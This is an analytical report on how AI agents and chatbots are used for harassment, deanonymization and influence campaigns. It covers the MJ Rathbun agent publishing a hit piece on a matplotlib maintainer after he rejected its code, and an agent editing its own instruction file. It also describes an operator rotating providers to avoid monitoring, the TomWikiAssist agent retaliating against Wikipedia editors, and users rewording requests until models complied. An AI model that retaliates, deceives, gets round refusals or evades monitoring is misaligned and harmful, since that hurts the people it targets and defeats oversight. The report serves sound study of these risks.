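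Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built a system that reads a user's public posts and infers facts such as their job, health problems and family situation. Profiling one Twitter user took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 at June 2024 prices. The same number of tokens would cost about 1.4 cents with Haiku 5.5. The researchers estimated, roughly and from their own attempts, that a person would need about an hour and cost $30. On Reddit, the system inferred an average of 86 facts per user, but the researchers had picked very active users with hundreds of posts each.

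When the target is anonymous, such as an employee who criticises their company under a pseudonym, the attacker first has to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the details that directly identified each user, then had an agent search the web for the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6, including failed attempts.

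Lermen and colleagues point out that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. The agent identified 25% to 52% of the users in two smaller sets from Reddit. The researchers argue that it did in minutes what could take an investigator hours, not that it noticed anything a skilled investigator would miss. In their view, pseudonyms have protected people mainly because few attackers would spend those hours.

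*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports a harder test, run in October. Wen and Li generated 822 fictional interviews from public facts about real people, removed names and other direct identifiers, and told agents to work out who each interview was based on. The five best setups were right 47% to 48% of the time and took 41 to 258 seconds. Two of them used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

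Another of the five used GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, according to OpenAI's *Pricing*. Based on the token counts Wen and Li published, each attempt costs about 14 cents, plus at most 10 cents for searches at OpenAI's rates. At 48% accuracy, each correct name costs around 50 cents. This is lower than the figure for Hacker News users, but the two tasks differ too much to conclude that the price has fallen since February.

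Accuracy is a bigger weakness than cost. The agents often offered several names for one interview, and for six of the better setups only 18% to 45% of all the names were right. When Wen and Li kept only the names that the model had marked as highly likely, 89% to 97% were right. An attacker can use the same filter, but a careless one, or an agent that nobody is supervising, may target the wrong person. The formula leaves out that harm because the attacker doesn't bear it. With the filter on, the setups identified 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors.

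An agent may also identify people without being asked to, so an operator who never meant to expose anyone could still end up with a name in the agent's notes. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents sometimes linked anonymous records to real individuals during harmless tasks, though they did so more often on request. In a set of anonymised Netflix film ratings, the agents re-identified 79.2% of people in the setting with the least information, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

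All of these studies support a low value for R, from a few cents to a few dollars. They are much weaker evidence that the research would be useful in an attack. Compiling correct facts is different from writing a damaging article, and none of the studies measured whether an agent can find information that would embarrass someone in front of their employer.

### Whether writing was ever the obstacle

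One objection to this arithmetic is that writing was never what held attackers back. The misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier have argued this about false news, as have the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They say people already had more false stories than they could read, while reach and attention were scarce. If that is right, cheaper writing only produces more text that nobody reads.

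Good evidence for this comes from politics. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Musser also concedes that maintaining fake accounts and finding channels for the material may cost some operations more than writing it.

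Prices for fake engagement strengthen the objection. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study which found that about ten euros could buy 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. At that rate, 5,000 comments would have cost 250 euros, about a tenth of the $2,500 for writing them by hand and not far above the agent's $166.50. So the comparison with writing by hand exaggerates how much has changed for an attacker who only wants volume and knows where to buy it. But bought comments are cruder, because the seller doesn't research the target, answer their replies or keep going for months.

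Harassment also needs fewer readers than propaganda. A propagandist has to reach thousands of people who have other things to look at, while a harasser only has to reach the target. The target has good reasons to read messages that may contain a threat, their address, or something their boss has also received. The low reach that made the 2016 campaign ineffective would be no problem for someone writing to one inbox.

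This reply seems right for messages sent straight to the target, as long as they get through. It is weaker for reputational attacks, which need other readers, though they may not need many. An accusation against a carpenter can do damage even if only three clients and a building firm read it, and an article about someone with an uncommon name has little competition in search results. One more hostile article about a celebrity would probably go unnoticed among the rest. The objection also applies to an attacker who hopes a real crowd will take up an accusation, because most posts never attract a crowd.

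Schroeder and colleagues reject the objection even for politics. They think human labour and slow, blunt messaging limited the 2016 campaign, and that language models remove those limits. They also expect coordinated AI harassment to drive some politicians and journalists out of public life before platforms can tell it from real anger. These are forecasts, and the one about harassment is easier to believe because it doesn't require anyone to change their vote.

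### The target's time

A campaign also takes up the target's time. Schroeder and colleagues contrast "infinite, expendable machine time" with the limited and emotionally tiring effort of the people on the receiving end, but they give no figures. If the target spends ten seconds on each message, enough to see whether it contains a threat, checking all 5,000 takes about 14 hours.

A person writing 5,000 messages by hand spends 167 hours to take up 14 hours of the target's time, or about twelve hours for every hour the target loses. With an agent, the attacker spends nine hours and the target still loses 14. The next 5,000 messages widen the gap, because the attacker has already done the setup and may only have to check on the agent now and then. If the target also reports or blocks each sender, at a minute a message, they lose 83 hours.

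Targets can use cheap models too. At Haiku 5.5's prices, sorting 5,000 short messages into threats, insults and ordinary mail would cost about 30 cents. That could spare the target most of the reading, but someone would still have to look at the threats and decide whether to call the police, and the filter might hide a real client's email.

Filtering doesn't protect the target of an article, because the harm comes from other people reading it. The target may have to write a rebuttal, explain the accusation to an employer and ask a website to remove the article. If that takes ten hours, the target spends as long responding as an attacker without an agent would have needed to research and write the article. An attacker with an agent might spend only half an hour checking it, a twentieth of the target's time.

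## Case reports of attacks by or through AI

By the estimate above, an agent can research and write an article attacking one person for about $6.30, not counting any time the attacker spends checking it. In February 2026 an agent published such an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, and its operator apparently didn't check it. This seems to be the best-documented attack by an agent on an individual, mostly because Shambaugh investigated it himself and wrote four long posts about it.

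### The matplotlib incident

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and it is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The Shamblog explains that the project was receiving a lot of poor code written with AI, so the maintainers had begun to require that a human show they understood each contribution. An account called MJ Rathbun then submitted a small change meant to speed up the library. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and closed the submission, which he considered routine.

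The agent published a log of what it did next, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code, and found at least seven accepted changes of the same kind. One of them had brought a 25% speedup, while the agent credited its own rejected change with 36%, and it used the comparison to accuse him of hypocrisy. About two hours after submitting the code, it published the article on its blog and posted a link under the closed request, addressed to Shambaugh by username. The log includes "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons learned, and one planned next step is to monitor whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down".

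The article was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's full name in the title. The agent accused him of prejudice, attributed the rejection to insecurity and wrote that he was protecting "his little fiefdom". It had also searched the wider web for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this", and it presented some invented details as fact.

Shambaugh doesn't think the agent found anything damaging about him, but it could still turn an ordinary record of volunteer work into an accusation.

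Shambaugh later reconstructed the timeline from GitHub's records. The data on The Shamblog show that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period and posted an apology before the period ended, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh calls himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He already knew the author was software, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might want to hurt him. He had removed his personal information from data brokers' sites and frozen his credit reports. He also had the skill to write a public reply and the time to spend hours on it the same day. He thinks the reply has worked, "for now".

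The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes Shambaugh as coming forward "at tremendous cost to his privacy". His reply worked partly because the story was new enough to spread worldwide. People who find such articles about themselves once they are common can't count on the same attention.

### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in an account that The Shamblog reproduces, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data, but there was no similar protection for the people it wrote about.

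The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, schedule its own work and blog about it often. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (One clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the rest of the denial makes sense only if a "not" is missing.) When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator replied that it should act more professionally.

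Most of the agent's character came from a plain-English file with lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the agent must not be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else is "fair game". Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak, the kind of elaborate prompt people often need to trick a model into misbehaving. The file contains little that a model checking its instructions for harmful requests would flag.

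The agent could also edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added. The operator may therefore not have written those lines, which best explain the attack.

The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider monitoring for harassment would have seen at most part of it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the model behind the agent as unknown.

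The agent ran for six more days after the attack. Only its operator could easily have stopped it, and nobody could identify them. The operator never explained why the agent kept running, but Shambaugh suspects they wanted to see how the experiment would turn out. He asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive.

### Whether a human ordered the attack

Shambaugh put odds on three explanations and listed the evidence for each.

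| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | 75% | It worked day and night, and produced long posts faster than a person could research and write them. The posts have the marks of AI writing, unlike the operator's misspelt prose. The operator denies involvement. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else. |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have invented the file, could have messaged the agent at any time in the 59 hours, and waited six days to come forward. Attention or trolling may have been the motive. |
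| A human posed as an AI | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before. By one early estimate, humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. |

He divides the 75% between two possibilities, that the operator wrote a combative file and that the agent made its own file more combative, and thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

Several writers doubted from the start that the agent had acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argued that the public information gave "no way of knowing" whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* judged that the agent's operator had probably prompted the attack. A reader commenting on security expert Bruce Schneier's *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), which linked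 to the story, wrote that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. One of Shambaugh's readers found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts, and suspected that a person role-playing through the agent had taken the rejection personally.

The sceptics have a point about the second explanation, that the operator told the agent to write the article. Much of the evidence for autonomy, such as the round-the-clock activity, the speed and the style, shows that software wrote the text. That makes a human impostor unlikely, but a one-line order to write an article about Shambaugh would have produced the same evidence. The evidence against such an order is weaker, consisting mainly of the operator's word, the apology, the lack of further attacks and the fact that nobody had much reason to expect the story to spread. A cryptocurrency named after the agent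 appeared within two hours of the story going viral, which suggests a profit motive, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were more likely behind it. The 20% probability he gives the second explanation may be a little low.

Whether the operator ordered the attack hardly matters for the effort involved, since the operator contributed one sentence at most. Shambaugh himself thinks people care too much about this question. But the answer affects who might become an attacker. If the operator gave no order, a person with no grudge against anybody produced a reputational attack by leaving a program running.

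### False quotations in the news

The attack led to a second false publication about Shambaugh. On Friday, February 13, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about the incident with quotations attributed to his blog that he had never written. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content from AI agents can become part of "a persistent public record".

Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI programs from copying it. In a post on The Shamblog soon afterwards, he guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotations, and that it had made them up because the block kept it from opening the page. 404 Media reported a compatible explanation from the reporter responsible, who said he was ill and in a hurry, and mistook a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog for Shambaugh's own words.

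Ars Technica took the story down the same day. In an *Editor's Note* (Ars Technica, 2026), the editor-in-chief called the fabricated quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh. The site later dismissed the reporter, according to OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026).

Nobody meant to harm Shambaugh here, and the invented quotations were mild. The retraction still caused him trouble, because some readers took it to mean that the story of the attack was false. He nevertheless considers the episode an example of accountability working. The public knew which organisation had made the mistake, and that organisation had a reputation to protect, neither of which was true of MJ Rathbun's operator.

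### What AI added to a sixteen-year campaign

James Florence Jr., an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed more than a dozen women he knew from 2008 to 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts reports in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* that he used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms. He broke into the women's accounts, posed as them, and posted thousands of fake sexual images alongside their names and home addresses. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison for cyberstalking and possessing child pornography.

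Florence programmed at least three chatbots with the name, image and personal details of one of the women. The chatbots posed as her in sexual conversations with strangers and gave out information on how to contact or find her. AI Incident Database's *Incident 916* names the services as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI.

Florence did something very similar to another woman without a chatbot, which allows an unusually direct comparison. He created a false persona for her, invented stories about her sexual tastes and posted her home address with an invitation to strangers.

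| What Florence wanted | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | Image generators | Photo-editing software |
| Strangers who contact the victim | Chatbots that posed as her and gave out her details | A false persona with her address, and posts urging people to shame her |
| News of changes to her profiles | None reported | Automatic notifications |

Unlike a static profile, a chatbot can answer strangers' questions at any hour and hold several conversations at once, so the chatbots probably persuaded some people whom a profile would not have. But Florence could already send strangers to a woman's home without chatbots, and had found ways to do most of the rest too. The AI Incident Database dates his first use of AI to around 2017, which seems early for chatbots like these and may refer to altered images. Even if that date is right, about half of the campaign came before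 he used any AI.

Florence is also a counterexample to the idea that human attackers run out of patience. Few people would keep going for 16 years, though.

Rate limits would hardly have affected Florence, since 62 accounts over 16 years is about four a year. He got his volume by giving strangers the material and encouraging them to use it. He has been in custody since September 2024, but many of the women still receive threatening messages from people who came across the material. A campaign can therefore continue after its organiser is in custody, even without an AI agent to run it.

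The harm in this case was far worse than in Shambaugh's, even though AI did much less of the work. Florence knew his victims, had access to their accounts and wanted to hurt them, whereas MJ Rathbun had only a public record of code changes to draw on.

A newer prosecution looks more like Florence's case than Shambaugh's. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) reports on a man accused of harassing a student for months through fake social media accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nude images. If the charges are accurate, AI supplied the images for a campaign that otherwise used old methods.

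### Unwanted messages without hostility

Agents have also bothered many people without attacking anyone. In AI Village, a project of the non-profit organisation Sage, AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue a new goal every week or so. Before Christmas 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. Under the instructions in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The ten agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to strangers.

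On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, about his career. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, reconstructs the agent's steps. At 18:37 UTC, the agent recorded that it had found Pike's email address in the data attached to a piece of his code. It typed the message into the ordinary Gmail website and sent it six minutes later. Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." to the email he received.

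The agent chose a person, found an address, wrote a message tailored to him and delivered it, which covers most of the stages of a pressure campaign. This was not harassment, because the agent sent a single polite message openly labelled as coming from an AI. A hostile message would have required the same steps, and the email service blocked none of them, although the model might have refused to write such a message.

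The agents' research had also improved. A blog post that November described how AI Village's Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, and most went to addresses the agents had made up, so many of the intended recipients never received them. By Christmas, at least some of the agents knew how to find real addresses.

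The human overseers stopped the emails by telling the agents not to write to anyone who hadn't contacted them first. Adam Binksmith, one of the overseers, conceded that they should probably have done so sooner. Willison at first thought it would be safer to take away the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a new one elsewhere. He may have overestimated the agents of the time, since those in *Agents of Chaos* had trouble registering for email accounts two months later.

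By the following autumn, the nuisance had become routine for some technology journalists. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes a stream of emails to the news site 404 Media that purported to come from agents. One sender, called Kudzu, wrote to dispute an article on the site. Its operator had told it to earn money, but it had spent $147.17 on computing and earned nothing, and it sought coverage of its failure from 404 Media. Another program found that 404 Media's site did not block it and offered to sell the journalists a $399 audit of which crawlers the site blocked.

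Koebler attributes most of this to people who ask agents to get them favourable coverage. The combined effect can resemble overloading even if no sender intends harm.

### Agents that complain to the authorities

In March 2026, a month after the attack on Shambaugh, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles. When volunteer editors noticed the articles' style, the account confirmed it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that one editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety stop in Claude models, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

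About a week later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been, and it answered. The safety string had no effect this time, apparently because the operator had since changed the code. The agent then drafted a formal complaint against an editor, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. The block prevented it from filing the complaint, so it asked uninvolved editors to file one for it. When it also lost the right to edit its own discussion page, it published a blog post about the editors and raised the matter on Moltbook.

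Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* reports that the operator later said he might have suggested writing about the episode, although it looks like a second case of an agent turning on the people who had rejected its work. This fits the sceptics' suspicion about MJ Rathbun. An operator can prompt an agent and hardly remember doing so, while readers see only the agent's apparent retaliation.

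The safety string may also have hindered Shambaugh. When he asked chatbots to look into the attack on him, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Two readers of The Shamblog pointed out that people had posted the same kind of string all over MJ Rathbun's pages, which would stop any Claude model that read them. If those strings ended his conversations, people trying to disable the agent also made it harder for him to find out what AI systems would tell an employer about him.

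Wikipedia's editors knew that the complaint came from an agent and could see that its account was blocked. Other authorities may know less about the source of a complaint. In October, bdnews24 relayed a BBC story under the headline *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). A false tip can do serious harm if it names a real person, since police have to take reports of a killing seriously before they know whether they are true.

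### Why nobody can count the attacks

On November 14, 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, the researcher Matias (2026) posted on Mastodon that he was looking for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. He expected both deliberate and unintended harassment by agents to become more common. He linked to one example, Shambaugh's first post.

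The AI Incident Database collects examples of AI harm in general, but its entries can't be used to count attacks. It files a case that closely resembles an earlier one as a "variant" of the first, so ten more attacks like MJ Rathbun's might not add ten incidents. The reports listed for an incident aren't always independent either. The MJ Rathbun entry has six, and at least three are Shambaugh's own posts. The database's *OpenClaw* page does qualify the central claim, saying that the agent "allegedly" published the article.

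The known cases also come from an unusual set of targets and agents. Shambaugh, Pike and van Rossum are programmers with an audience, and the staff of 404 Media report on technology for a living. They could recognise an agent, investigate it and get other people to pay attention. The carpenter from the earlier example would probably see only a nasty article by a stranger. MJ Rathbun, TomWikiAssist and the AI Village agents all admitted to being AI, whereas an agent that hides this well enough won't appear in case reports. Less than two weeks after Wikipedia's editors first flagged TomWikiAssist, they reported another suspected agent that ignored warnings and disguised where its connection came from.

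Even if the number of attacks were known, the rate would be hard to calculate. Shambaugh wrote in February that people had already installed the software behind such agents on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. If MJ Rathbun's attack had been the only one, the rate would be less than one per 100,000 installations. If a hundred others had gone unnoticed, it would be closer to one in a few thousand. The evidence is consistent with both estimates, and the rise in reports since late 2025 could come from more attacks, more agents or more journalists who know what to look for.

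The cases show that an agent can research a named person, write an attack on them and publish it within about two hours, using an ordinary setup and no jailbreak. None is a confirmed example of an agent keeping up hostile pressure on one person for weeks. The closest is an account in a comment under Shambaugh's last post, where someone calling themselves Miss Kitty says they had to delete a social media page after a stalker set 300 bots on them, programmed with their personal information and insults. The commenter gives no evidence, and the bots may have been simple scripts.

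## Enforcement records of AI companies and platforms

Case reports depend on targets who notice an attack and can write about it. AI providers and social networks see attacks from the attacker's side, and some publish enforcement records describing the misuse they found and what they did about it. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, is one of the most detailed on harassment and includes the case of a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement.

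### China's "cyber special operations"

The user had a single account and mostly used ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. OpenAI banned the account and searched the public internet for traces of the campaigns.

The status reports describe about 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams in others. They mention more than 100 tactics, thousands of fake accounts and over 300 foreign platforms. The teams supposedly also ran open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI confirmed none of this, and the user may have had a reason to exaggerate, since people often write status reports to impress a superior.

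Some of the individual campaigns were easier to check.

| What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos of Jie Lijian, a living dissident | Voice of America had reported such posts in 2023, and an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" posted an obituary that August |
| A website exposed personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same unusual name in its logo, which OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence operation in 2024 |
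| Fake accounts on Bluesky posed as leading dissidents | Five accounts that appeared to impersonate the dissident Hui Bo, all created on December 5, 2024 |
| Operators tied three dissidents to a sex scandal | Posts on several platforms that always named the same three people together |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident | No public trace |
| Teams used the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | No confirmation, though OpenAI had caught other users in China trying to use open-weight models |

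These matches make it likely that the user knew about real campaigns, but they don't prove that the user's colleagues ran all of them. The user's claims are still the only evidence of the operation's size, and CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that the evidence comes from one account. The general picture is still plausible because in 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents and of doxing one of them.

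The case is weaker evidence about what AI adds. The fake obituaries spread in August 2023, and the posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Assuming two minutes per post, as in the cost model, writing them would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. If the operation employed hundreds of people, these posts would have taken little of their time, although the user also claimed millions of posts on Chinese networks.

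Much of the other work took place offline. In one case, according to the user, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online as if they were authentic. An agent could circulate the pictures, but a person would still have to put up the posters.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and would soon become prime minister. The draft plan had six parts, including negative comments about Takaichi and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on it.

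At the end of the month, the user came back with a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead. The report included five of the six parts, omitting the one about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI found a hashtag from the report, roughly "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. The accompanying posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. CyberScoop thinks the group probably used a different model, though people who already had a plan and a large staff might not have needed one.

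Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) highlights a refusal that can't have delayed the campaign by more than about two weeks.

The social networks probably did more to limit the operation. According to the user, they took down almost 200 of its accounts within the first few days. This is also only a claim, but it is more believable than most because it reflects badly on the operation. OpenAI found that the campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views and its most popular image on Pixiv had 108, though more successful posts may have disappeared with the deleted accounts.

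Replacing the accounts would have been cheap. At the average US price of 26 cents per phone verification, 200 new accounts would cost $52, and at the Japanese price just under $1,000. Such removals can keep a new campaign from building an audience, but the cost of new accounts is unlikely to deter a police force.

### Why few views can still mean serious harm

Fewer than 150 of the 50,000 posts (less than 0.3%) had more than 300 shares or comments, according to the user's figures. Such low engagement would make the operation a failure as propaganda, but it may still have worked as harassment, which only has to reach the target.

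The user described a campaign against one pro-Taiwan account on X. More than 50 fake accounts supposedly posted hostile comments, sent the owner terrorist images in private messages and filed fake reports. A researcher who measured public engagement would see only the comments.

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far material spreads. Category One covers material that stays within a single community on one platform, and the higher categories cover material that reaches wider audiences and the mainstream media. The scale is sensible for judging attempts to sway voters, but it doesn't measure whether a person under attack is frightened or has stopped posting.

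The user's reports mention dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI could not confirm these claims but advises against taking them lightly. At the end of November 2025, the pro-Taiwan account was still active, as were the accounts of Hui Bo and another target, Li Ying, the dissident known as "Teacher Li". The campaigns had not silenced these three, though people can keep posting while avoiding certain subjects. It is unclear how many of the 50,000 posts targeted individuals. Low engagement probably did mean little harm for Takaichi, who had a government and a press office to support her.

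Reach matters more for reputational attacks, and it depends heavily on who posts the material. OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated seven tweets with one prompt, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. An attacker who can generate unlimited text but has no followers will reach few people unless someone with an audience picks up the story.

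Influence operations can reach an audience through newspapers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and local employees who didn't know whom they were working for produced much of the material from their fake research centre. So AI-written text doesn't explain the operation's unusual reach. But the operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked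 documents, and a forged document about a private person could do great damage if journalists believed it.

Influence operations can also harm people who aren't their targets. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that some of the institute's supposed researchers say they had no affiliation with it. Anyone who searches for their names may now find them linked to a Russian propaganda campaign.

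### False reporting in practice

Hui Bo had about 11,000 followers on X. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to his tweets, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about what he wrote. They also created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people who searched for him would find the fakes.

In late November 2025, OpenAI found that X had restricted his account and that a search for his name brought up the impostors instead. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, and X might have restricted the account for some other reason, but the result matched what the user said the operators wanted.

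AI can make a false complaint more convincing. The user suggested that some of the fake reports included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. The user also quoted an official as saying that operators had forged US county court documents to get a platform to remove something. The operators never finished the attempt, but the official thought it showed potential.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds two cases of mass reporting. In one, a user who may have been a contractor for Chinese state security planned coordinated complaints against Uyghur journalists abroad, especially those at the Uyghur Post. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone carried out the plan. In the other, a unit associated with Iran's domestic security agencies used Claude to build a bot that files mass reports on Telegram, and other operators then used the unit's tools.

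Banning the unit's Claude accounts may not stop a bot like that, because a finished program can file complaints without further help from the model. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in another case, where a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so the ban stopped further development but not the surveillance.

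### What happened after models refused

OpenAI's next report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), includes both a refusal and a failure to refuse. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first seems to have belonged to a private technology company working for provincial governments. Its users asked for short insults to post at the X account where Li Ying publishes protest footage and censored news from China. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

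The second group obtained large batches of short comments in Chinese, some of which harassed dissidents. OpenAI doesn't explain why the model complied. The users often asked for a fixed number of comments in a colloquial tone, which may have looked less hostile than asking for insults aimed at a well-known dissident. Mixing in requests for comments on tariffs and American technology policy may also have made the model more likely to comply.

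Several users in Anthropic's report got around a refusal:

- A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, in order to provoke action against them by the security forces. Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.
- Claude identified a dossier on a Malaysian politician as material for political defamation. The user negotiated milder wording and carried on.
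- A user linked to Chinese police asked for a weekly report on potential troublemakers. Claude refused at first, but after another prompt it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to bring under "control".

In the first case, the refusal may still have protected somebody, because an accusation without a name is less dangerous. Refusal achieved less in the other two cases.

These examples probably make refusal look less effective than it is. When a model declines to write an insult and the user gives up, the company has no campaign to investigate and little reason to publish anything. Controlled tests measure refusal better because researchers can count every request.

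### How many cases involve agents

The table covers ten cases from the reports by OpenAI and Anthropic in which the targets included particular people.

| Case and source | Actor | Degree of automation | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takaichi campaign (OpenAI, February) | User associated with Chinese law enforcement | Chatbot, for planning and editing | Sanae Takaichi | Model refused; campaign went ahead with little engagement |
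| Other "cyber special operations" (OpenAI, February) | The same user | Chatbot, for editing; hundreds of staff and local models claimed | Hui Bo, Jie Lijian and other dissidents | One account banned; some campaigns left public traces |
| Insults to Li Ying (OpenAI, June) | Probably a Chinese government contractor | Chatbot, plus requests for code to automate logins | Li Ying | Model refused; accounts banned |
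| Bulk comments (OpenAI, June) | Users with apparent links to Chinese public security | Chatbot, for batches of comments | Chinese dissidents | Model complied; accounts banned |
| Mass-reporting plan (Anthropic) | Possibly a contractor for Chinese state security | Chatbot, for planning | Uyghur journalists | Plan written; accounts banned |
| Election platform (Anthropic) | Istanbul technology company | Custom software running about 1,000 fake accounts | Malaysian opposition politician | False dossiers written despite some refusals; account banned |
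| Mass-report bot (Anthropic) | Iranian security unit | Custom software | Telegram users | Bot built; accounts banned |
| Dossiers on critics (Anthropic) | One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | AI persona with standing instructions | UN human rights experts | Dossiers written, effect unknown; account banned |
| Cloned activist (Anthropic) | People linked to an Iranian opposition group | Shared agent with long-term memory | An activist and his contacts | Agent deceived the contacts; accounts banned |
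| Doxing service (Anthropic) | One French-speaking hacker | Agents for break-ins, custom software for searches | Members of a political movement | Search service published on the dark web |

In five of these cases, people typed requests into a chatbot and did most of the other work themselves or with colleagues. In the Malaysian and Iranian security cases, people used a model to write software for repetitive work. The last three cases involve agents or something close to them.

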